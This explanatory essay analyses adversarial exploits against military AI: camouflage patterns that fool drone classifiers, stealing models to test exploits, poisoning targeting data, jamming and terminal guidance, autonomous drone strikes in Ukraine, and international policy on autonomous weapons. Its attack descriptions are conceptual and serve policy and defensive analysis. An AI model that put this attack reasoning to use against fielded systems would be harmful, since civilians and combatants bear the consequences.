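If an attacker would lose three times as much from a failed invasion as he would gain from a successful one, he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of success. Five exploits that each have a 40 per cent chance of working would give him a 92 per cent chance that at least one works, if their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because he would have designed all five using the same stand-ins for the defender's systems.

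An attacker unsure whether a paint pattern will fool the other side's drones could learn more by driving a few painted vehicles past them and watching for a reaction, but this might give the exploit away. Stealing the drones' model would be safer because the attacker could test the pattern in private, though they would still have to guess the lighting, distance and camera quality.

It is harder to say how long an exploit against a learned model lasts. There appears to be no public study that follows exploits through successive versions of a fielded military model, so any figure is a guess. Revising software is partly comparable to retraining a model. Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list copy of the RAND study's key findings, describes "zombie" flaws that still work in old versions of a program but not in the latest one, because its makers have since revised the code. Retraining changes a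 model's weights throughout, so it might destroy exploits by accident more often than code revision does. But attacks often transfer between separately trained networks, and variants of the ring attack on KataGo still worked after more than a year of further training.

A flaw the defender knows about is also harder to remove from a model than from ordinary software, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. The European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, warns that fixing one weakness in an AI system may make others worse.

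### How secret exploits can cause a crisis

A state that holds a secret exploit expects to do better in a war than its opponent thinks it will. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such private knowledge can prevent a settlement. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, and a war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. The defender trusts its drones and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it will accept no less than 0.5 of the territory. Without an exploit, the challenger thinks it has a 40 per cent chance and will accept as little as 0.3. These demands add up to 0.8, so a deal is possible. With an exploit, the challenger thinks it has a 70 per cent chance and demands at least 0.6. The demands then add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both sides.

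The challenger could remove the disagreement by demonstrating the exploit, but the defender would then fix the weakness. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study this trade-off between using a secret capability for political influence and preserving its effect in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. An article in War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successful disclosures of the Cold War. Knowing that these aircraft existed did not enable the Soviet Union to detect them on radar.

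An exploit against an image classifier is a poor candidate for disclosure by these criteria, because the defender may need only some new training images to counter it. A state with many exploits could still reveal one as a warning. Holmes suggests that a state can often show what it can do while hiding how. This works for a missile's range but less well for a camouflage pattern, because any convincing demonstration lets the other side photograph the pattern. If the state merely announces that it has an exploit, its opponent has little reason to believe it.

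*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses the same problem using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday weapon fails to deter an attack because nobody outside the Soviet leadership knows about it. An exploit held in reserve may help its owner win a war, but it likewise can't deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists.

An exploit that may soon stop working also creates pressure to act early. If a force announces that it will replace its drones' software next month, an enemy with an exploit against the current version should expect the exploit's persistence to fall sharply, which in the model lowers the threshold for using it. During a crisis, the enemy may decide to attack before the update. The defender may also have reason to attack first, while its drones still work, if it suspects that the enemy is about to blind them.

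### Telling an attack from a malfunction

When a system fails in a crisis, its operators may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. Suppose a surveillance model has a 2 per cent chance of failing on its own in any week. In a quiet week, the chance that an enemy attack disables it is 0.01 per cent, so there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that a failure was caused by an attack. In a tense week, the chance of such an attack may be 2 per cent, and a failure is then about equally likely to be an attack or a fault. The failure looks the same to the operators in both weeks, but in the tense week their government may treat it as the start of a war.

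The mistaken report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows that an ordinary AI error can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cites one of CNN's sources, who said the episode "almost started a war". If the boarding had gone ahead, American investigators would have had to ask whether someone had planted the false information, and China would have had to decide whether to believe the Americans had made an honest mistake.

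Deliberate interference can also have effects the attacker did not intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that a state that poisons an opponent's data to fool a targeting system may instead cause civilian harm or escalation, partly because military systems increasingly mix secret data with commercial and public sources. For example, a small deception meant to hide some launchers could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

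### RAND Europe's study of strategic stability

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) is among the few studies to examine these effects directly. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned the study, which RAND's European branch published on 29 September. The researchers analysed five scenarios in which someone attacks AI systems in armed forces or critical national infrastructure, and asked how each would affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

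The scenarios led RAND to five findings:

- If adversaries and allies merely believe that Britain's AI systems are vulnerable, its defence becomes less credible.
- Attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence in favour of offence.
- The difficulty of distinguishing an attack from a malfunction, and of identifying the attacker, creates room for miscalculation and mistrust.
- Groups other than states can increasingly carry out such attacks, which makes it harder still to identify who is responsible.
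- Some command and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on the conventional side could accidentally affect the nuclear side and lead to escalation.

The first finding means that a weakness can do political harm before anyone exploits it. An ally that doubts British systems would work in a war may make other arrangements, even if no exploit exists. Britain would find it hard to reassure that ally, because a secretly vulnerable system would have the same record of peacetime success as a sound one.

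Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is. The finding about offence also needs weighing against the view of Zhang and colleagues that many attacks are impractical. Both can be right, because Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment, while the new study includes attacks on infrastructure and decision-making. Whether offence gains overall depends on how often exploits work against models the attacker has never seen. Neither study measured this for a fielded system.

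RAND advises governments to prepare for recovery as well as make systems more robust. Its recommendations include fallback options, reviews after serious incidents and channels for talking to adversaries. Such a channel might help after a malfunction, though a government that had attacked deliberately would also deny knowing about it.

The Atlantic Council, in a study with NATO, is less alarmed about nuclear risk. It concludes that using AI-enabled weapons does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that governments will respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. It agrees that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. However, participants in its exercises knew that the war was not real.

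### Whether doubt restrains both sides

Secret weaknesses might also make war less likely. If both sides rely on brittle systems and know it, neither can be confident of a quick victory. An attacker needs his exploit to work and his own systems to survive any exploits the defender has saved. If he puts the chances at 70 and 60 per cent, and the two are independent, his plan has a 42 per cent chance of success. He should not attack if he would lose as much from failure as he would gain from success.

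Window offers some support for this argument, since Britain and Germany each held back the device for fear that the other would copy it. The history of hacking offers more support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad strategic effects many people predicted, partly because attackers could not be confident of the results. He expects AI to remove some of the obstacles, above all the shortage of experts who can carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

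Doubt restrains a government only if its leaders feel it. Commanders know about the exploits they hold and have seen their own systems succeed in exercises, but they cannot see the exploits the enemy is saving. Both sides may therefore overrate their chances, in which case secrecy encourages the attack that mutual doubt was supposed to prevent. Doubt can also push a government to strike first if it believes its systems work now but may not later.

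The restraint over Window was also temporary. Britain began using it once its leaders judged that they had more to gain than to lose, partly because the German bomber force had become much weaker than their own. Mutual doubt is most likely to last between states that depend about equally on vulnerable systems, because a state that relies on them much less than its opponent has less reason to hold back.

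## What human control costs under jamming and time pressure

A person can correct a weapon's mistakes only with a working link to the weapon and enough time to decide. An enemy who cannot fool the operator may still cut the link or leave the operator too little time. This problem is harder for advocates of human control to answer than automation bias, because it applies even to an operator who never makes a mistake.

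### How jamming cuts the link

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer broadcasts on the same frequencies and drowns out the signal. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report. The report describes large Russian transmitters that disrupt wide areas, and portable jammers that protect a single valuable object within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres.

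Even a weak jammer can protect a target at close range, because radio signals fade with the square of distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter have equal power and nothing blocks either signal, then at the drone:

jamming strength / control signal strength = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

Suppose a drone pilot is 10 kilometres from the target, and a jammer at the target is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is halfway there, it receives the control signal and the jamming at equal strength. When it is 250 metres from the target, the jamming is about 1,500 times stronger. Some radios resist jamming by switching frequency, so the point at which the link fails depends on the radio.

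A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 9 seconds to cover those last 250 metres. A lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight on will miss it. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. CSIS adds that the signal can lag by two or three seconds even when it gets through, and that Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukraine's own drones.

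### Letting software finish the attack

Terminal guidance removes the need for a radio link to the pilot in the last part of the flight. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine, the pilot flies the drone towards the target area while watching a display of signal quality. If jamming begins, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The pilot then finds a target in the video and locks on to it. After that, the software keeps the target in view and steers the drone towards it, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

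The software only has to find the same object again in each new frame, not identify it, so an adversarial pattern that makes a classifier mistake a lorry for a bush may have no effect on it. An enemy would need a different attack, such as one that shifts the lock from the lorry to something beside it.

The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the drone has locked on. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on at 300 metres flies for 11 seconds before impact, while one that locks on at two kilometres flies for 72 seconds. A longer range lets the pilot choose the target while the drone is still clear of the jammer, but it also leaves more time for a civilian car to pull up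 beside the target.

### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

Bondar's figures for CSIS, the most widely repeated, are success rates of around 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, though going from 10 to 80 per cent would be eightfold. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation, so for them the improvement is between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold.

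These are estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the equipment, and CSIS doesn't give counts of launches and hits. A strike also counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", which may mean hitting a tank but not its weakest point. More than a year later, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited the same range.

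Newer claims are no easier to check. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law says its module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts hits, so using ten times as many drones with the same hit rate would produce the same increase. The number in use has probably grown greatly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-guided drones made up about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's purchases, and that Bondar thought the armed forces wanted at least half in 2025.

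Even the company's lowest figure, a doubling of the hit rate, would halve the number of drones needed for each hit. A force that insists on a radio link until impact therefore needs many more drones for each hit, though how many more is uncertain.

Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, which radio jammers cannot affect. Hindustan Times reports that Russia was the first to use them on a large scale. The pilot can keep control until impact, but the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, making it unsuitable for a drone that has to fly 100 kilometres.

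### Reports of attacks without a link

A pilot using terminal guidance must see the target before the link fails. In 2026, journalists reported two cases in which drones had apparently found targets without a link.

The better documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), reports that operators programmed a drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas. They also said they had found a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted files included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of target the drone could recognise.

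Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The computer alone proves little, since a drone could use it only to navigate or to follow a target a person had chosen. The missing antennas are better evidence that no pilot was involved. The best evidence that the software chose the target is the code, which only Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described.

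It is therefore well established that Russia has sent drones with onboard computers and no radio link against the city, and software probably chose the final target on 6 July. People still chose the petrol station, but McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives to use more autonomous drones will end human targeting altogether.

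The Ukrainian case is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode near the town of Chasiv Yar. The drones flew to a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody has published video of the attack. The drones sent none back, so even the people who launched them had to infer what had happened. The area was under attack, so something else could have killed the soldiers.

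Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The claim therefore depends on one man who works in the industry. However, Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, acknowledged that the country's armed forces were testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that select their own targets. There are no reported deaths from those tests.

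If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, his test predates two studies that found no such weapons in use. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomy in this sense was not yet present on the battlefield, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described both sides as adding limited machine-learning functions on the way to fully AI-powered drones. Researchers could easily have missed a single secret test.

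### When there is no time to decide

Missile defence raises the same problem without jamming. If a warship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds at 900. In that time, the crew must detect and identify it, and an interceptor must reach it. A gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres has between 2 and 5 seconds to stop it.

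For this reason navies have long accepted automatic modes in close defence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it on. Its range is short, few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, and the crew on board can switch it off.

The case for automatic fire against a supersonic missile does not apply to every kind of air defence, because slower attackers leave more time to respond. A Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so a defender who detects one 30 kilometres away has about ten minutes. Odessa Journal reports that Fedorov, while he was minister, claimed Ukraine's new interceptor drones automate up to 95 per cent of an engagement. An operator still chooses the target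 and authorises the attack.

Even slow drones are a problem in large attacks, because one operator may have to deal with many of them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 30, 2026* (2026) counts 358 missiles, drones and decoys in a single night's attack. If they had arrived evenly over two hours, one person approving every engagement would have had about 20 seconds for each.

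An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a person under time pressure ends up approving whatever the machine proposes, which leaves the force with "the worst of both options", a slower defence with no real check. The article recommends either narrowing the task until a person can properly review it, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards accordingly. Its figures on speed come from hacking, where attackers now often exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day. It accepts that the argument is harder to make for lethal force.

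### Baiting a defence into firing

A defensive system has to fire at anything that behaves like a missile, so an enemy can trigger it with a decoy. It can also fire at the wrong thing without anyone trying to fool it. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

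Bait can work even if the defender knows that most of the objects are decoys. Let p be the chance that an object is a real missile, H the harm the missile would do, and c the cost of firing an interceptor. If the interceptor always hits, the defender should fire whenever:

p > c / H

If a missile would do $10 million of damage and an interceptor costs $500,000, the defender should fire at any target with more than a 5 per cent chance of being a missile. The attacker can send up to 18 decoys with each missile and still draw fire at all of them. When interceptors run short, the cost of firing one rises above its price, because an interceptor fired at a decoy is unavailable for a later missile. If that cost reaches $4 million, the threshold is 40 per cent, and two decoys per missile are enough to make the defender hold fire.

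A person who approves each shot faces the same calculation as the machine, so human approval does little to prevent wasting shots on decoys unless the person is better than the machine at telling decoys from missiles. Approval does more to prevent repeated attacks on the wrong target, as Scharre argues from the Patriot shootdowns.

Russia's attacks show why drawing defensive fire can be worthwhile. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs about $35,000 and that fewer than 10 per cent reach their targets, yet rates the drone as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia has been sending more missiles and fewer drones because Ukraine is short of interceptors for ballistic missiles.

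### A column of lorries under jamming

How much control is worth its cost depends on what an enemy could gain from an exploit. Four arrangements are possible:

- **Approval of each strike.** A pilot keeps control until impact.
- **Approval before the link is lost.** A pilot chooses the target, and software completes the attack.
- **Limits on area, time and target type.** The drone searches by itself, but only on a set stretch of road, for a set period and for one kind of vehicle.
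- **Full autonomy.** The drone searches wherever it can fly and attacks any military target it recognises.

Suppose the enemy has mixed 20 dummy lorries into a convoy of 20 military lorries driving along a road 60 kilometres behind the front. This is a realistic target. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes Ukraine's large-scale use of AI-guided drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres against Russian supply convoys.

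The attacker sends 24 drones. Portable jammers protect the column, so 15 per cent of piloted drones hit the object they aim at, compared with 75 per cent of drones that steer themselves at the end of the flight. Pilots recognise every real lorry but mistake one dummy in five for a lorry. To keep the comparison simple, the drones' software does equally well under ordinary conditions. Each drone attacks a random object from among those its pilot or software accepts as lorries.

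The enemy exploits the software with a pattern that makes it miss 15 of the 20 real lorries and mistake all 20 dummies for real ones. Pilots search the video themselves, and the pattern doesn't fool them.

| Arrangement | Hits without the exploit | Hits with the exploit | Hits if the link fails before the column is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | 3 lorries, 0.6 dummies | no change | none |
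| Approval before the link is lost | 15 lorries, 3 dummies | no change | none |
| Limits on area, time and type | 15 lorries, 3 dummies | 3.6 lorries, 14.4 dummies | no change from either case |
| Full autonomy | 15 lorries, 3 dummies | 3.6 lorries, 14.4 dummies | no change from either case |

Terminal guidance keeps the pilot's judgement and recovers the hits that the portable jammers prevented. It is clearly the best option against this exploit as long as the pilot can see the column. But if pilots look only at objects that the software has marked, they see 5 real lorries and 20 dummies, and accept 4 of the dummies as targets. Although a person approved every target, 10 hits then land on lorries and 8 on dummies.

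Long-range jamming changes the comparison. Let j be the chance that the link fails before a pilot sees the column, and q the chance that the enemy has the exploit. With terminal guidance, the attacker can expect 15(1 − j) hits on lorries. Drones that search by themselves can expect 15 − 11.4q. They do better when:

j > 0.76q

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy has an exploit, searching without a link produces more hits on average once the chance of losing the link early exceeds about 23 per cent. That chance could easily be higher on a heavily jammed front. Advocates of human control therefore have to accept that a force that follows their rule may score far fewer hits, even against an enemy who might have an exploit.

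The average doesn't show how soon the force would learn of each failure. Pilots who lose their video know at once that something is wrong, but a drone with no link sends nothing back. The attacker may therefore believe it has destroyed the column when its drones have mostly hit dummies. Unless another drone or a satellite inspects the road afterward, the next 24 drones will probably make the same mistake.

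The last two arrangements have the same results against the column but differ in what else the drones can hit. Suppose there is an average of one civilian vehicle per 20 square kilometres that the software would mistake for a military lorry. A permitted area of 10 square kilometres would contain an average of 0.5 such vehicles, while a drone free to search 500 square kilometres could come across 25. Concealing the lorries increases the risk to civilians under full autonomy, because a drone that overlooks the lorries goes on searching and may attack a civilian vehicle in the next town. A drone with limits stops when its time runs out.

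An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* recommends a similar division of work, in which an operator guides the drone to the target area and it searches alone only from there. An error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Ayeza Areej's article for Homeland Security Newswire also calls for limits on where and when weapons that learn may operate, and for reliable ways to deactivate them. Jamming may block an order to deactivate, so the drone needs a timer and a boundary that work without a link.

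Limits protect people only if the permitted area and target type are fairly safe. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently limited to a small area and a narrow type of target, but the area was a petrol station in a city.

### Replacing control with command

Some researchers think that control of each action is the wrong goal. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Meaningful Human Command*. They define "meaningful human control" as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. They argue that such control needs communication links an enemy can disrupt, removes the speed that makes autonomy useful, and defeats the purpose of building autonomous systems.

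One alternative is to apply mission command to machines. In mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result required and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would act on its own within the commander's intent. The commander would remain responsible, and the machine could keep operating when the link fails.

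An earlier version by Devitt (2023) is more concrete. It borrows from medicine, where patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. A commander would similarly specify which actions a weapon may take in a range of situations, such as when it loses its link.

Mission command depends on qualities that machines may lack, as Hepworth and colleagues partly concede. They list its principles with an earlier assessment of whether each applies to machines. The answer is no for mutual trust, "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative, and yes for risk acceptance and competence. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that a machine is more likely to misinterpret or exceed its orders in a complex environment.

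A drone ordered to destroy military lorries on a certain road may also be deceived into attacking a painted dummy or a bus that its software has labelled a lorry. As far as its software can determine, the drone has followed the commander's intent, and stating that intent more clearly would not have changed the label. A human subordinate can be deceived too, but may notice passengers getting out of the "lorry" and hold fire.

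Responsibility is also disputed. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, so responsibility never disappears. The Cipher Brief assigns more responsibility to developers, testers and the officials who approve a system, because someone who cannot check a machine's decisions is not really making them. An enemy's exploit makes the dispute harder to settle, since the commander may have given a reasonable order and the developer may have tested the software against every deception known at the time.

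Command by intent is easiest to justify when the commander turns the intent into limits a machine can follow without understanding the intent, such as a stretch of road, a half-hour period and one type of vehicle. In practice, this is the third arrangement in the lorry example. It is just as vulnerable to an exploit, and it caps harm outside the permitted area in the same way.

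## What military AI policies require on adversarial vulnerability

Diplomats have already drafted rules that would restrict an autonomous weapon to a set area, period and type of target, like the limits on the drones in the lorry example. These rules are usually meant to protect civilians from unpredictable weapons, not from weapons an enemy has deceived. When governments write about deception, they mostly treat it as an engineering problem and say developers must test, secure and monitor the system and be able to switch it off. Very few treat it as a reason to limit what the system may do.

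Unlike an engineering duty, a limit on area or time still restricts how widely a force can use a system that has passed its tests, so it also caps the damage from exploits that the testers missed.

### The American directive

The most specific requirement is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Developers must show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take feasible countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure covers spoofing, jamming and decoys as well as coding errors and human mistakes.

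Testing a weapon against an adversary who adapts is much harder than testing it against a fixed set of tricks. The repaired KataGo would have passed a test against the original ring attacker, but that attacker began winning again after further training. Meeting the directive's standard in full would require an opposing team to keep looking for new exploits after each repair. But testers decide which countermeasures are practicable, so if they shared RAND's view that many adversarial attacks are infeasible, they might leave those attacks out.

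The directive comes close to treating deception as a reason for human control. It is meant to make failures, including those an enemy causes, less likely and less harmful. But it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended area and time must stop or ask its operator for instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt.

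After any later change to the software, testers must check that its safety features still work. This reduces the risk of regressions but slows the patches that the permissive argument relies on.

ARI still described the directive as current policy in April 2026, three months after the Pentagon, now the Department of War, published a new AI strategy. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wants the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In ARI's view, the department considers delay a greater risk than adopting AI before settling questions of safety and oversight. If this pressure shortens testing, the search for new exploits would be easy to cut, because nobody can say in advance when such a search is complete.

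### NATO, Britain and the international declarations

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. In the published summary of the 2021 version, NATO warns that hostile states and groups will probably try to exploit defects in the allies' AI. It calls on members to protect their systems from manipulation and sabotage, partly by stress-testing them in security audits. The allies also agreed that they should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

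Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, implements the ministry's principle that AI must be reliable and secure. It makes named senior officers responsible for this and treats attacks on models and their data as a security risk.

Being able to switch a system off helps only if someone notices that it has gone wrong, and operators are unlikely to notice when it overlooks a hidden tank.

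The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding. The dozens of states that have endorsed it promise to give military AI well-defined uses, to test its safety and security throughout its life, and to keep the ability to deactivate it. The declaration does not discuss enemies who try to deceive military AI.

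The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul mentions malicious use of the technology as a source of risk, but only in general terms. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that included human responsibility and robust testing, but the United States and China did not.

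The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons express concern about an arms race, the spread of the weapons and a lower threshold for war. They call for diplomats to keep negotiating but don't specify what developers should test. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states supported a resolution that year asking for a set of treaty elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

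### The Geneva negotiations

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2019, the convention's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons was discussing in December 2025, mentions neither danger nor any other form of enemy deception.

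Several measures would still limit the harm an exploit could do. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The limit on the number of attacks directly reduces what Scharre calls damage potential. States should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning, which would make it harder for an enemy to corrupt the weapon in the field. They should also test the weapon in realistic simulations, take steps against automation bias and be able to deactivate it.

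| Policy | Reference to enemy manipulation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Adaptive adversaries, spoofing, decoys | Realistic tests, cybersecurity, senior review |
| NATO strategy (2021) | Manipulation and sabotage | Security audits, ability to deactivate |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Attacks on models and data | Reliability, security, named senior officers |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None, beyond security in general | Tests, well-defined uses, ability to deactivate |
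| REAIM documents (2023–2026) | Malicious use in general | Human responsibility, tests |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | None | Further talks |
| Geneva guiding principles (2019) | Hacking and data spoofing | Consideration of safeguards |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | None | Tests, ability to deactivate, limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks |

Negotiators also argued over whether to require weapons to be predictable and reliable, which would have come closest to a duty to resist deception. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes participants complaining in January 2026 that the December draft lacked earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. The wording was back in the July draft. On 3 September, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to save the paragraph by explaining its terms more fully.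 He says in a transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war.

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to the design and development of weapons. The organisation says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. A state can do little about an exploit once a weapon is in action, so removing the references to design matters as much as removing the word "reliability".

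Delegates also disputed word order. In OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean participant describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", the order that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland and Norway secured a sentence saying that people must use their judgement to decide what compliance requires, however they exercise control. The dispute resembles the choice between an engineering duty and a limit on use, although no delegate is reported to have mentioned deception.

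### Systems outside the definition

The negotiators are discussing weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. A system like Maven falls outside this definition because people check its output before an attack. The chatbot that wrongly identified the Chinese ship's cargo also falls outside it. The Geneva rules would not apply to either system, even if an enemy deceived it.

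The final wording also seems to exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained that this means a group people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone that a pilot has locked on to one lorry would presumably fall outside the rules, while a drone sent to find any military lorry on a road would fall inside. This is a sensible place to draw the line for adversarial brittleness, because the first drone only has to follow an object and the second has to recognise one. But Pakistan feared that states would treat everyone who matches a profile, such as people carrying long objects, as a specific group. A farmer with a tool could fit that profile without any enemy deception.

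### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the convention's review conference to begin negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

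The expert group could therefore still restore the 2019 reference to hacking and spoofing, or require tests against an adversary who adapts. The United States already requires such tests domestically, so it would have little reason to object to the tests themselves, though it might object to an international rule requiring them.

### The ICRC's case

The ICRC, which promotes the law of war, supports binding limits for other reasons. It sets out its case in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which does not mention enemy deception. Commanders must be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, so the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. It also asks for two rules that the July draft lacked:

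- **No autonomous weapons that target people.** The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- **Only targets that are military by nature.** Tanks, warships and military radars qualify. A civilian bus that has carried troops does not, because it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

These arguments would still matter if developers solved adversarial brittleness. A drone that nobody could trick into misidentifying a bus might still fail to detect that the soldiers had got out. Better software might eventually recognise a surrender or track who was on the bus, so the ICRC's legal argument also depends partly on technology. Its ethical argument is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, however good the technology becomes.

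An argument based only on brittleness gets weaker as systems improve. In the lorry example, drones that searched without a link did better once the chance of losing the link early exceeded about 23 per cent, assuming a 30 per cent chance that the enemy had an exploit. If better training cut the chance of an exploit to 5 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 4 per cent, and a commander on a heavily jammed front would have little military reason to keep a pilot involved. The argument would also fail if the people checking the system were as easy to deceive as the system itself.

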